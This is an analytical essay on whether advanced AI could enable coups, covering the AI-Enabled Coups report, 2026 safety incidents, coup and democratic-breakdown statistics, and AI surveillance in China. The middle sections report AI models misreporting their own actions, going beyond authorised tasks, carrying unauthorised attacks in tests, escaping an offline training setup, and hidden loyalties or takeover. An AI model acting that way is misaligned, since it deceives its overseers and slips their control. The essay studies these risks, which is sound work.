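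Several people in the chain of command had slowed the operation. An officer in the capital's defence command repeatedly held up airspace clearance for the helicopters because nobody would tell him their mission, which delayed the troops by about forty minutes. The head of the special forces testified that Yoon told him by telephone to drag lawmakers out, and that he did not carry out the order. Yoon denies giving it. When the Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office in April 2025, it said the Assembly had been able to vote quickly because citizens resisted and because soldiers and police did their duty half-heartedly.

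Most of these soldiers and police went where their superiors sent them but then did as little as possible. Their slowness gave the Assembly time to vote, and the vote gave them a legal reason to leave. If the constitution had not given lawmakers that power, or if the lawmakers had stayed at home, an hour or two of delay might have achieved nothing. An automated force would not have held back like this unless its designers had built in a reason to.

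### How AI could replace supporters

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), a report for the research organisation Forethought, makes the most detailed case that AI could remove this check. It considers AI that surpasses the best human experts in fields such as strategy, weapons development and hacking, and that can control robots able to replace soldiers. It argues that such systems would make coups more likely in three ways, even in established democracies.

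One danger is an AI workforce that is openly loyal to the leader of an institution. A president might insist that military robots obey the commander-in-chief, and the designers might train them to follow both the law and the president without specifying which takes priority. If the president later gave an unlawful order, some of the robots might obey it, even if nobody had intended a coup when they were designed. Davidson and colleagues doubt that designers can easily avoid this problem, because leaders have legitimate authority and a machine may lack the information to judge whether an order is legal.

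AI systems could also have hidden loyalties. A system might appear to serve the army or the civil service while serving someone else, most plausibly an executive of the company that made it. If AI systems do most of the work of building their successors, fewer human engineers would be able to notice a hidden loyalty. Researchers have trained models that conceal a goal until a certain condition arises, but Davidson and colleagues judged in April 2025 that such deception was still basic and easy to discover.

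The remaining danger is exclusive access, in which a few people can use far more capable AI than everyone else. It would not require any army to adopt robots, because the group could use the AI for planning, propaganda or weapons research. Davidson and colleagues support this with an estimate of how much work one company's AI could do. By 2030 the largest AI company might have enough chips for about 10²³ calculations per second, and estimates of what a human brain does range from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷. If AI made as good use of each calculation as a brain does, the number of human-equivalent workers would be between

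10²³ / 10¹⁷ = 1 million and 10²³ / 10¹³ = 10 billion.

Each AI copy could work all 8,760 hours of the year, nearly five times as many as an American employee. Even the lowest estimate of their number would therefore equal almost five million full-time staff, more than the civilian workforce of the US federal government. The calculation is rough, as the wide range shows, and it assumes AI has become as good as people at the work. It also covers only mental work, so a company could have a billion AI planners and still lack guards for its buildings.

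Davidson and colleagues argue that AI could give a few people the opportunity to seize power, but they make no claim about how many would want to. They accept that the dangers depend on AI much more advanced than the systems of 2025, and they think countermeasures could make the risk very low if work on them starts early enough. They recommend that AI companies write rules that forbid their systems to help with a coup, let independent groups test and audit the systems for hidden loyalties, and adopt security measures that apply even to senior executives. They want governments to buy military AI from several suppliers and make sure that no single person can direct enough of it to stage a coup.

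### What AI can do in 2026, and who controls it

AI has come closest to premise 1 in computer security and analysis. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that its GPT-6 Astra model had reached the "critical" level in cybersecurity. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, a model at this level can, given the right tools and access, find unknown weaknesses in secure systems and work out how to attack them without human help. Armed forces already rely on AI too. The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight* cites a March 2026 Washington Post report that the US military was using Anthropic's Claude model to support its bombing campaign in Iran.

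These examples concern desk work, and replacing soldiers is much harder. In July 2025 a Ukrainian brigade said it had captured a Russian position using only flying drones and ground robots, but people steered the machines remotely, and others charged and repaired them. A commander who wanted to use such machines against a parliament would still need the operators to agree. No army has shown that it could hold a capital without human troops, so premise 1 is partly true for analysts and still false for soldiers.

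Whether premise 2 is true depends on what "a few people" means. Davidson and colleagues noted in April 2025 that only Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had ever led the rankings on a demanding test of scientific knowledge. Meta and xAI also train models at or near the most advanced level, and Chinese companies such as DeepSeek compete with all five. So a small number of executives decide how the most capable systems behave, but they work for rival companies in at least two countries. The premise is false today if it requires one group to control AI that nobody else can match.

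Anyone with suitable hardware can run an open model, which its developer lets the public download. The research group Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that the best open models trailed the best closed ones by about three months on average. Davidson and colleagues had suggested that groups with less money would need longer, from one to a couple of years, to match a frontier model. According to the figures they cite, the cost of developing a frontier model grows 2.5-fold each year, while the computing needed to reach a given level of performance falls to a third. If a frontier model costs $1 billion, a follower could match it two years later for about $110 million, but the new frontier model would by then cost more than $6 billion, so followers could keep matching past frontier models without catching up to the current one.

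A short delay may become harmful. Davidson gives a 40 percent chance that better software alone would bring as much progress as three years at recent rates in the first four months after AI fully takes over AI research. A rival four months behind would then trail by as much as GPT-2, an early model that struggled to write a coherent page, trailed ChatGPT. The 40 percent figure is one researcher's judgment about something that has never happened. Someone who rejects it has much less reason to expect the stronger form of premise 2 to come true.

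### Whether AI obeys the people who own it

Replacing disobedient soldiers with AI is of little use to a plotter if the AI also disobeys. On 28 September 2026 OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that in some tests the model did not accurately disclose what it had done. It also tended to go beyond the tasks its users had authorised without checking with them first.

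Mint describes a trade-off behind this failure. The new model was less prone to give up on difficult tasks, but OpenAI struggled to combine that persistence with respect for limits. In a separate incident on 20 September, a different OpenAI model that was supposed to work offline during training found a way to reach a public chatbot. The monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, and staff stopped the training run about two and a half hours later.

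The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, had found similar behaviour in GPT-6 Astra. According to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*, the model completed an unauthorised attack in 29.2 percent of simulated runs, compared with 6.3 percent for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra sometimes continued after reasoning that the action was outside its permitted scope. The institute ran the tests without OpenAI's usual safeguards and warned that the model may have behaved differently if it recognised the simulation.

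These results are discouraging for a would-be dictator. A failed coup can end in prison or death, so a plotter would want more reliability from an AI system than a company wants from an office assistant. Plotters also need secrecy, and a system that contacts outside services or misreports its own actions could expose them.

But none of this protects the public the way a reluctant officer does. The models in these tests overstepped their limits to finish a task, whereas the officers in Seoul stalled because they doubted that the task was legal. A system that is poor at respecting limits could still be willing to help with a coup. Davidson and colleagues add that someone might attempt a coup with AI that only appeared loyal. The coup could succeed until the AI took power for itself.

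The evidence will also soon be out of date. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* reports that OpenAI plans to find the cause of the problems and keep the same underlying model for future versions. Companies have strong commercial reasons to make AI more obedient. If they succeed without also teaching it to refuse unlawful orders, they will remove an obstacle to premise 1.

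### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026 Anthropic, a supplier of military AI, refused to allow the use of Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. It had a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million and was the first leading AI company to put its models on classified government networks. The Pentagon demanded the right to use the technology for any lawful purpose.

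When Anthropic held out, President Donald Trump and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced on 27 February that they would exclude the company. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* reports that Hegseth formally declared Claude a "supply chain risk" on 3 March. The department then ordered its offices to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days and barred contractors from using them in defence work.

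Two courts have reached different results under different laws. On 27 August, Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, ruled that the department had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising the government. Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government's Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation* reports that she found no credible threat behind the designation. On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the exclusion under a second, broader law. The majority held that Anthropic had "manipulated" its product, as that law uses the term, by training Claude to refuse certain tasks. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the judges did not doubt the company's good intentions but considered them irrelevant. Anthropic disagrees with the ruling and may seek further review.

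The ruling does not stop other parts of the federal government from using Claude. Anthropic's victory in California also did not require anyone to buy Claude. Judge Lin left the government free to choose its suppliers, according to National Law Review's *Anthropic v. DoW*.

The dispute counts against premise 2 in one respect, because the president and the defence secretary could not get the AI they wanted from the company they had hired. The military was also slow to remove the company's AI, and was still using Claude in Iran a month after the announcement. But the government can turn to another supplier when one refuses, just as it could turn to the next official in line when the attorney general refused in 1973. After the appeals ruling, a company that builds limits into its models also risks losing its defence business. Davidson and colleagues had recommended putting rules against misuse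 into government contracts, and that safeguard now looks weaker in the United States.

There is a serious argument for the Pentagon's position. Unlike a company's executives, an elected government answers to voters and courts, and a company that can decide what an army's software will refuse to do has considerable power. The skill needed to train publicly known limits into a model could also be used to train in a hidden loyalty. Neither side accused the other of planning a coup, so the case is evidence about who can set limits on military AI, not about anyone's wish to seize power.

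### The White House accord

Four days after the appeals ruling, on 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes its four commitments. Each company will monitor its models for dangerous abilities and unintended hacking, have an internal team check those controls, work with an independent outside auditor, and have an independent board committee oversee the results.

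None of this is legally enforceable. Trump called the accord "morally binding", according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. The same article lists the heads of Microsoft and Palantir among those who attended the meeting but did not sign. The accord leaves open whether its measures should later become law. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it names no common auditor or standard testing method, so each company can choose who examines it and how.

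The commitments could still help a little against an AI-enabled coup. An auditor checking whether a model behaves as intended might find a hidden loyalty, and an independent board committee could make it harder for a chief executive to act alone. But an AI system that faithfully obeyed a president's unlawful orders could pass every check in the accord. The four commitments don't limit what a government may do with AI, how many military systems one person may command, or how long a company may keep its best model to itself.

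### Reasons to expect that rulers will still need people

Many people doubt that any group could keep powerful AI to itself. If opposition parties, courts, journalists and rival states have good AI too, they can use it to uncover a plot and organise against it. Open models lag only a short time behind the best closed ones, which supports this view. Davidson and colleagues agree that a takeover would be hard if everyone had the same capabilities, but they expect companies to withhold the most dangerous ones from the public. Companies also use new models internally for months before releasing them. Access to AI also does not give people weapons. A citizen with a good model could not stop an armoured vehicle, although a rival general or a foreign government might.

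AI also needs data centres, electricity, spare parts and people to maintain them. Technicians could shut down a usurper's machines, much as Berlin's workers did in 1920. Robots might eventually do this work, and Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate that the running cost of a humanoid robot could fall from about $18 an hour to below $1, though they concede that robots able to match people at every task would need significant technical progress. Time matters more here than cost, because a data centre can run without maintenance for much longer than the three days the Moscow coup lasted or the six hours of Yoon's martial law. Dependence on technicians is therefore weak protection against a quick seizure of power (premise 3), but much better protection against a regime that has to last for years (premises 4 and 6).

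Armies are usually slow to adopt new technology and have strong reasons to be careful with weapons that choose their own targets. Davidson and colleagues agree that militaries will be cautious, but think competition between the United States and China could rush them. They also point out that past coups have succeeded with only a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening. A small automated force might therefore be enough for a coup well before machines had replaced most soldiers. But the plotters would still have to deter the human majority of the army from fighting back, and a threat to use machines that nobody had tested in such a situation would be unconvincing. If adoption takes decades, legislatures will have many chances to set rules first.

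AI could also make coups harder. In a podcast for the Future of Life Institute, Davidson suggested giving important work to AI systems that follow the law and report suspicious activity to several powerful people, which would help maintain a balance of power. The soldiers in Seoul had to guess whether their orders were lawful, with little information and their careers at stake. A well-designed AI system would have no career to protect, and its designers could make it refuse ever to act against a legislature.

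This would work only if the people who control the AI wanted such limits or could not remove them. Davidson and colleagues admit a powerful leader might strip away many safeguards on the way to a coup. They hope some safeguards would survive because no single person could remove them, such as limits that a supplier enforces through the technology. Anthropic set limits of this type on Claude, and the Pentagon responded by removing Claude.

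## How often power is seized and democracies break down

Nobody has yet seized power with AI in the way premise 3 describes. But political scientists have counted hundreds of attempts to seize power without AI, and how many of them succeeded.

### Coups since 1950

*Coups and Regimes*, an analysis of Powell and Thyne's dataset, lists 491 coup attempts since 1950. About half of these (245) succeeded by 2024, according to *Leadership Transitions and Survival*. Attempts were rare, however. The dataset covers more than 12,000 country-years (one country observed for one year), so there was roughly one attempt for every 25 country-years and one success for every 50. Eleven countries account for nearly a third of the attempts, and Bolivia (23) and Argentina (20) had the most.

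Coup attempts have become rarer. Powell and Thyne's original list had 457 between 1950 and 2010, or about 7.5 a year. Their later total of 491 implies 34 more by 2024, or about 2.4 a year. GZERO Media's *Coups ain't what they used to be* attributes part of the decline to the end of the Cold War, when the superpowers lost interest in backing coups against governments they disliked. Of the 34 later attempts, 18 seem to have succeeded, about the same share as before, although GZERO says attempts have also become less successful. The figures for later attempts are rough because they come from subtracting the old totals from the new ones, and Powell and Thyne also correct old entries. In August 2026 they announced substantial revisions.

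Coups have continued since those totals. In October 2025 an elite army unit ousted Madagascar's president, Andry Rajoelina. In late August 2026 soldiers in Niger fought overnight against troops loyal to the military government, which took power in a 2023 coup. Asadu (2026), in *Inside the 24-hour mutiny that threatened Niger's ruling junta*, reports that the loyalists defeated the mutineers with help from Russian troops.

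A success rate of one half also depends on what counts as an attempt. The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project* lists 472 successful coups, 408 failed attempts and 281 conspiracies between 1945 and early 2026. Plotters succeeded in 54 percent of cases excluding conspiracies and 41 percent including them. Even 41 percent is probably too high an estimate of the chances for someone who is only thinking about a coup, since no list contains the plots abandoned before anyone noticed them.

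*Seizing Power* (2014), by the political scientist Naunihal Singh, treats a coup as a coordination problem among officers to explain why some attempts succeed. Most officers care less about who governs than about ending up on the winning side and avoiding a battle within their own army, so each tries to guess what the others will do. If most expect the coup to succeed, they go along with it, and so it succeeds. Plotters therefore seize a broadcasting station early, announce that they are already in control and hide any sign of resistance, which Singh calls "making a fact". Generals are better at this than sergeants because they can summon other commanders and give orders through normal channels.

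The theory fits Moscow in 1991 well. State television showed Yeltsin standing on a tank, and Yanaev's hands shook at the plotters' press conference, so commanders such as Grachev had good reason to wait. It fits Niger less well, because officers there did not all settle on one side and foreign troops helped decide the result. *Niger's failed coup exposes cracks in the military* (Cascais and Barry, 2026) describes a deeply divided army with poor pay and equipment. Officers in such an army may find it hard to agree on who is likely to win.

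### Income and age

Coups are only one way for a democracy to end, and wealth protects against all of them. *Modernization* (Przeworski and Limongi, 1997) counts how often democracies became dictatorships at each level of income, using data on 135 countries from about 1950 to 1990. It measures income per person in 1985 dollars, adjusted for purchasing power.

| Income per person | Years of democracy | Breakdowns | Chance per year |
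|---|---|---|---|
| Up to $1,000 | 72 | 9 | 12.5% |
| $1,001 to $2,000 | 245 | 14 | 5.7% |
| $2,001 to $4,000 | 334 | 12 | 3.6% |
| $4,001 to $7,000 | 341 | 4 | 1.2% |
| Above $7,000 | 619 | 0 | 0% |
| All democracies | 1,611 | 39 | 2.4% |

A democracy with a 12.5 percent chance of breaking down each year lasts eight years on average. According to Kaufman in *Democratic Resilience in the United States*, the richest democracy to fall in this period was Argentina, which had reached a per capita income of $6,055 before its 1976 coup.

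Przeworski and Limongi asked whether growing rich turns dictatorships into democracies or only helps existing democracies survive. They favoured the second explanation, because several dictatorships, including Singapore and East Germany, lasted for years at incomes where most countries were democratic.

Treisman (2023), in *How Great is the Current Danger to Democracy?*, found that long experience of democracy also protects against breakdown, and concluded that breakdown in the United States was extremely unlikely. An earlier draft, *Is democracy in danger?* (2021), reports that 73 percent of breakdowns, as measured by the widely used Polity rating, happened in countries that had been democratic for less than 20 years and had incomes below $10,000. Excluding foreign occupations, no democracy had failed with an income above about $26,000 or after more than 52 years.

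Treisman estimated a 0.04 percent yearly chance that American democracy would fail, as measured by the Polity rating, using a statistical model based on income, growth, political history and conditions abroad. The estimated risk for Germany in 1932 was 115 times as high. The American economy would have had to shrink by about 62 percent in a year to raise the country's estimated risk to that of Chile in 1972, the year before the Chilean coup.

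There are two reasons to be careful with these reassuring numbers. First, the historical limits are not fixed. In an earlier article for Good Authority, Treisman wrote that no democracy had failed above $22,000, but by two of the ratings in the later draft, Hungary's democracy failed above that level in 2018. Second, the model's estimates change in response to a leader's conduct only after experts have lowered the country's democracy score. *Democracy's Troubles Should Be No Surprise* (2026) argues that older, more historical theories would have pointed to the risk of backsliding in Western countries, particularly the United States.

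### The latest figures on backsliding

The largest source of democracy scores is Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), a University of Gothenburg project that draws on the judgments of thousands of country experts. In *Democracy Report 2026*, Nord, Altman and colleagues (2026) find that in 2025, 44 countries were becoming more autocratic, up from 12 in 2005, and 18 were becoming more democratic. They treat a decline as starting when a country's electoral score, on a scale from 0 to 1, falls by more than 0.01 in a year, and include it only if the total loss exceeds 0.1. Some of the 44 were already autocracies that became harsher, so fewer than 44 were democracies in decline.

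The United States is on the list. Its score for liberal democracy, which covers courts and legislatures as well as elections, fell so far in 2025 that only six countries have had a larger one-year drop since 2000. Five of those had military coups, and the other was Tunisia during its president's self-coup. Nord and colleagues' measure of Congress's ability to constrain the president fell by a third. But American elections had hardly changed, and Nord and colleagues still class the country as an electoral democracy.

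Whether democracy is in steep decline worldwide depends partly on the choice of average. Democracy is back to its 1995 level for the average country, but to its 1978 level for the average person, because countries with huge populations, such as India, have declined. Treisman used several ratings and found that the share of countries that are democracies was still close to its all-time high. The experts' ratings are also disputed, and *Global Challenges to Democracy* mentions the concern that experts' standards may have shifted, so that they now give lower scores for conduct they would once have tolerated.

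### One country, several reference classes

To estimate the chance that American democracy will break down within ten years, a forecaster could compare the United States with several groups of countries, whose records differ widely. V-Dem's January 2025 policy brief adds a group made up of countries where backsliding has already begun. Since 1994, democracy has broken down in 41 of the 49 backsliding episodes with a known outcome.

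| Reference class | Record | Resulting estimate |
|---|---|---|
| All states | Coups succeed in about 2% of country-years | 18% in ten years |
| All democracies, 1950 to 1990 | 39 breakdowns in 1,611 years | 22% in ten years |
| Rich, long-established democracies | Treisman's model with V-Dem ratings, 0.07% a year | 0.7% in ten years |
| Democracies already backsliding | 41 breakdowns in 49 completed episodes | 84% by the end of the episode |

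The highest estimate is 120 times the lowest, although every row is based on real data. Statisticians call this the reference class problem. Any case belongs to many classes, each with its own frequency, and a forecaster cannot determine from the frequencies alone which class to use.

The rows also measure somewhat different events. The figure for all states counts coups, which can replace one dictator with another, so it doesn't strictly measure democratic breakdown. Estimates for rich democracies also depend heavily on how failure is defined. If it means losing Freedom House's "free" status, Treisman's estimate of the yearly risk for the United States is 0.6 percent, or about 6 percent over ten years.

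The 84 percent figure may overstate how often backsliding ends in breakdown. V-Dem's count leaves out 15 episodes that had not finished. If democracy survived in all of them, the share would fall to 41 out of 64, or 64 percent. The count may also miss countries where the government weakened a few checks and then stopped, because their democracy scores fell too little to qualify. *How democracies prevail*, an earlier study of the same kind of episode, counted 36 breakdowns in 59 cases since 1993, or 61 percent. *Why Democracies Survive*, which covers 1920 to 2019, found that backsliding was followed by survival more often than by breakdown, the opposite of V-Dem's result. V-Dem also found that a little over half of the breakdowns since 1994 were later reversed, so even if the 84 percent is correct, the chance of lasting autocracy is lower.

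The usual advice is to choose the narrowest reference class that still contains enough cases. For the United States, that would be rich, old democracies where serious backsliding has begun, but there are hardly any. Kaufman calls the United States by far the wealthiest country to face a serious threat of breakdown, so it may have no comparable cases on wealth, the most relevant measure.

A forecaster can do better by starting with one reference class and adjusting for what makes the country unusual. Suppose backsliding on this scale precedes every breakdown of a rich democracy but also occurs in 5 percent of rich democracies that survive. Observing it would then multiply the odds of breakdown by 20, raising the estimate from 0.7 percent to about 12 percent. The 5 percent is a guess, and a forecaster who put it at 1 percent would get about 41 percent. The two forecasters could investigate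 their disagreement by studying how often rich democracies recover from such declines.

### When an event has never happened

Przeworski and Limongi found no breakdowns in a combined 619 years of democracy in countries with per capita incomes above $7,000. The risk was not necessarily zero, because a small annual risk could also produce no breakdowns in a sample of that size.

The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace gave a simple estimate for such cases in the eighteenth century. If an event has happened *s* times in *n* trials, his rule of succession puts the chance of it happening on the next trial at (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2). With no events, this becomes

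1/(*n* + 2).

For 619 years, the formula gives 1/621, or 0.16 percent a year. It follows from assuming, before seeing any data, that every rate from 0 to 100 percent is equally likely. That is an odd assumption about rich democracies, where a yearly risk of 90 percent is less plausible than one of 1 percent, but it makes little difference when the record is long.

The "rule of three" answers another question, how high the true rate could be without making the clean record very surprising. If the yearly rate is *p*, the chance of *n* years without an event is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *n* times. Setting this equal to 5 percent and solving for *p* gives an upper 95 percent bound of roughly

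3/*n*,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. For 619 years the bound is 0.48 percent. Przeworski and Limongi's own statistical model, which also used information from poorer countries, estimated 0.06 percent.

A longer record lowers the bound but still leaves room for a good deal of risk. Take an illustrative 2,000 country-years without an event. The rule of three then allows a rate of up to 3/2,000, or 0.15 percent a year. Over the next 30 years, 25 such countries would live through 750 country-years. At the upper bound, the expected number of events is 750 × 0.0015, or about 1.1, and the chance of at least one is

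1 − 0.9985⁷⁵⁰ ≈ 68 percent.

For a single country, the chance over 30 years would be 4.4 percent. Laplace's rule gives a lower yearly rate of about 0.05 percent, which implies a 31 percent chance of at least one breakdown among the 25 countries over the same period. So observing 2,000 country-years without a breakdown does not rule out a better-than-even chance that at least one of these countries will have one within 30 years.

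These calculations wrongly treat every country-year as a separate draw. Denmark had nearly the same constitution, army and politicians in 1986 as in 1985, so a second quiet year there adds much less evidence than a quiet year in a country not yet counted. Countries also suffer the same shocks, as they did in the 1930s. Suppose the 2,000 country-years came from 40 countries over 50 years, and that democracies fail only in decades when the world economy collapses. The record then contains five draws, one for each decade. The rule of three is too crude for so few draws, but the exact calculation gives an upper bound of 45 percent for the chance that the next decade is a bad one.

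Shared causes may also lead several countries to break down at the same time. An expected 1.1 breakdowns among 25 countries could reflect a 22 percent chance that five break down at once, with no breakdowns otherwise. Military AI could produce this pattern if many governments bought systems with the same hidden loyalty from one supplier.

### How well statistical models predict

Governments have paid for models that try to predict which countries will become unstable. The best known comes from the Political Instability Task Force, a group of academics whose work the CIA has funded since 1994. *A Global Model for Forecasting Political Instability* (Goldstone et al., 2010) describes the model, which predicts civil wars, mass killings and collapses of democracy from only four variables: regime type, infant mortality, armed conflict in neighbouring countries and state discrimination against minorities.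 Two years in advance, it distinguished countries that became unstable from those that did not with more than 80 percent accuracy.

That accuracy still produces many false alarms, because instability is rare. Suppose 4 of 160 countries are about to become unstable, and the model correctly classifies 80 percent of those countries and 80 percent of the rest. It will flag about 3 of the 4 and about 31 of the other 156, so roughly nine in ten of its warnings will be false.

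V-Dem's forecasts of regime change had a similar problem. Morgan and colleagues trained machine-learning models on about 450 variables to estimate which countries would drop to a less democratic category in 2019 or 2020. Treisman checked the forecasts and found that seven electoral democracies had become autocracies, three of which were among the 20 the models had ranked most at risk. Four liberal democracies lost that status, and three of them were on a second list of 20. Together, the two lists contained 6 correct warnings and 34 false alarms. There were only about forty liberal democracies at the time, so 20 chosen at random would probably have included two of the four.

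Treisman's own models used far fewer variables and caught four of the seven and all four of the others. But he ran this test in 2021, when he already knew the outcomes, which makes it easier to choose a model that works. A forecaster can also be right by chance. In early 2022, GZERO Media named Niger as the West African country most at risk of another power grab, and Niger's army took over in 2023, but we can't judge much from one success without a count of the misses.

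Models can also be used to predict how many democracies will fail, rather than which ones. Treisman used data up to 1999 on income and the strength of the state to predict the number of breakdowns between 2000 and 2018. He predicted 22 using the Polity rating, which matched the actual count, but only 19 using V-Dem's, by which there were 40. Adding growth and earlier political history raised the V-Dem prediction to 46, but nobody in 1999 would have known that the simpler model would predict too few.

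These models are useful for deciding where to watch more closely, since a false alarm there does little harm. They are a poor basis for drastic action, such as cutting off a government's access to AI. None of them includes a measure of how much an army or civil service relies on AI, because no country in the historical data relied on it.

### Whether the rates apply to AI-enabled attempts

The historical record is a sensible starting point because, even with AI, someone still has to want power, see an opportunity and take a great personal risk. Past rates reflect how often that happens. Armies in 2026 are also still made up of human soldiers, so anyone who attempted a coup soon would face much the same coordination problem as earlier plotters.

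Many leaders have also used the powers of their office to stay in it. By Polity's rating, elected incumbents caused 49 percent of democratic breakdowns since the early 1800s, and coups caused 44 percent. By Freedom House's rating, which starts in 1972, incumbents caused 76 percent. A president who misused AI would probably be more like these incumbents than like coup leaders, but a company's leaders would resemble neither group.

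In countries where coups are already common, about half of past attempts succeeded, so AI could at most double the number of successful coups unless it also led to more attempts. In rich democracies, attempts are so rare that most of any increase would have to come from more attempts. AI could encourage them if it reduced the number of accomplices plotters needed.

The main reason to distrust historical rates is that AI could weaken whatever has kept rich democracies safe. Przeworski and Limongi describe a theory in which rulers of developed countries cannot govern by command, because complex work requires employees' active cooperation. Treisman cites research suggesting that educated and well-connected citizens are better at monitoring and resisting leaders. If these explanations are right, rulers who could replace workers and officials with AI would need less of that cooperation. Rich countries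 could then lose some of their protection, and they will probably adopt AI first. But other explanations are possible, and Treisman finds it disturbing that we know so little about why democracies last.

Singh's theory raises a similar doubt, because an automated unit would not wait to see who was winning. A plotter could also use AI to fake signs of victory, such as a video of the president resigning. But the government could use AI to expose the fake. Officers who knew how easy such videos were to make might also distrust every broadcast, which would make it harder for them to coordinate on either side.

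A forecaster can keep the historical rate and state separately how much AI changes it. At Treisman's rate of 0.07 percent a year, the chance of a breakdown in the United States over 30 years is about 2 percent. If AI tripled the yearly rate for the whole period, the chance would be about 6 percent, and if AI multiplied the rate by ten, about 19 percent. People who accept the same historical rate can still disagree about the multiplier, and counting past coups can't settle that disagreement. Evidence about whether one commander can direct an automated force, and whether that force would refuse an unlawful order, is much more relevant.

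## Whether digital surveillance and AI make repression more effective

Premise 4, that the resulting rule suppresses opposition at home, has more direct evidence than any other premise. Police in several countries already use AI to watch people, so researchers can compare places with more of this surveillance to places with less. They have measured arrests, protests and whether governments survive. A government can succeed on one of these measures and fail on another, for example by arresting more people but still facing more protests.

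### How digital tools help rulers suppress opposition

Frightened people hide what they think, so rulers have trouble identifying their opponents. East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had about one spy for every 66 citizens (Frantz, Kendall-Taylor and Wright, *Digital Repression in Autocracies*, 2020). Few dictatorships could build an organisation that large, but many can buy surveillance technology and train a small staff to use it. In China, police have linked ID scanners in hotels, internet cafés and ticket offices to a list of people they consider a threat. When someone on the list, such as a petitioner with a grievance, books a train to Beijing, the system alerts the local police, who send officers to stop the trip (Xu, *To Repress or to Co-opt?*, 2020).

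Police may also try to predict who will cause trouble. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) cites Moscow residents who had joined earlier protests and reported that police arrested them before major holidays, although nobody had planned a protest. Guessing which dates are risky is much easier than guessing which people are. Suppose a city of 10 million has 1,000 residents who would organise a protest, and a system correctly classifies 99 percent of organisers and 99 percent of everyone else. It would flag 990 organisers and about 100,000 other people. The list would be nearly useless to a government that wanted to arrest only organisers, but a government willing to detain 100,000 people could still use it.

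AI also lets censors check far more text and images than people could review. If censorship fails, a government can shut off the internet, as Iran did during protests in November 2019. But heavy censorship deprives rulers of information too. Frantz and colleagues cite research showing that China's censors often leave complaints about local corruption online, which helps the leadership monitor its officials.

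Cameras may deter people even when nobody is watching the footage. In Nandong's mathematical model in *State surveillance and collective dissent*, citizens expect a well-informed government to repress more, so surveillance can create a climate of fear. But when citizens also have access to public information, surveillance can give them an opportunity to coordinate and so encourage dissent. *Digital Authoritarianism and the Future of Human Rights* (2021) presents another model, in which technology may strengthen authoritarian control even though it also helps opponents organise. Since reasonable models give different results, only data can settle which effect is larger.

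Better information may also change whom a government represses. In Xu's theory, a protest needs both radicals, who start it, and moderates, who make it large. A ruler who cannot tell them apart spends money on welfare and public services to keep the moderates content. Once surveillance reveals the radicals, the ruler can save money by arresting them and spending less on everyone else. The ruler also has less need for mass violence, which can turn the public against a regime and split its leaders.

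Xu expects rulers who use digital surveillance to depend less on soldiers. If police arrest the organisers at home before a crowd gathers, no officer has to decide whether to fire on it. This would weaken the check provided by soldiers' reluctance to use force, which helped to stop the plotters in Moscow in 1991 and President Yoon in Seoul in 2024.

### Whether surveillance reduces unrest

*AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) is the most careful test of whether AI reduces unrest. It compares news reports of 9,267 episodes of local unrest in China between 2014 and 2020 with about 28,000 contracts that police and other security agencies had signed with makers of facial-recognition AI. In one 2018 contract, a police department in the north-east ordered a system that had to cover at least 30 million people.

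A simple comparison of places with more and less police AI would make the technology look useless or even harmful, because police buy it where they expect unrest. When unrest in a prefecture (the level of government between county and province) rose by one standard deviation, AI purchases rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. Purchases were only slightly higher just before the unrest, so the police seem to have been reacting to it.

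Beraja and colleagues used weather to test whether unrest caused the purchases. A thunderstorm can affect whether people gather in the street, but it gives police no other obvious reason to buy facial recognition. An algorithm searched combinations of 18 weather measurements for those that best predicted local unrest, taking into account whether unrest was happening elsewhere in China that day. When the weather made unrest more likely, police bought more AI in the following quarter. The estimated effect was between 0.35 and 0.38, but it depends on how the algorithm randomly divides the data, and the median across 100 random divisions was 0.24.

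To find out whether the AI worked, they asked whether the same weather led to less unrest in prefectures where the police already had more AI. With all their controls, the result was

effect of weather on unrest = 0.95 − 0.27 × AI stock,

where the AI stock is the number of standard deviations above the average. In a prefecture with an average stock, the effect of weather is 0.95. One standard deviation more AI lowers it to 0.68, a cut of 28 percent. The margin of error is wide, and the data are roughly consistent with any cut from 2 to 54 percent.

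Cameras without AI had no effect on unrest, while AI and cameras together cut the weather's influence on it by at least half. AI bought by public bodies such as hospitals and schools had no clear effect, which suggests the result does not simply reflect better local government. By a rough calculation, however, the difference between the estimates for police AI and other public AI is not quite large enough to rule out chance. Neither past unrest nor the career ambitions of local leaders explained the result.

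The estimated benefit also appeared only when the weather favoured unrest. In average weather, one standard deviation more AI prevented less than a twentieth of an episode per quarter, while the average prefecture had 2.4 episodes. Beraja and colleagues do not claim that China's stability depends mainly on AI.

They also found that repression helped the AI industry. Companies that won their first police contract after a period of local unrest produced about 49 percent more software over the next two years, including more products for ordinary businesses. These companies also became about three times as likely to start exporting. If this continues, spending on each round of repression could fund better tools for the next.

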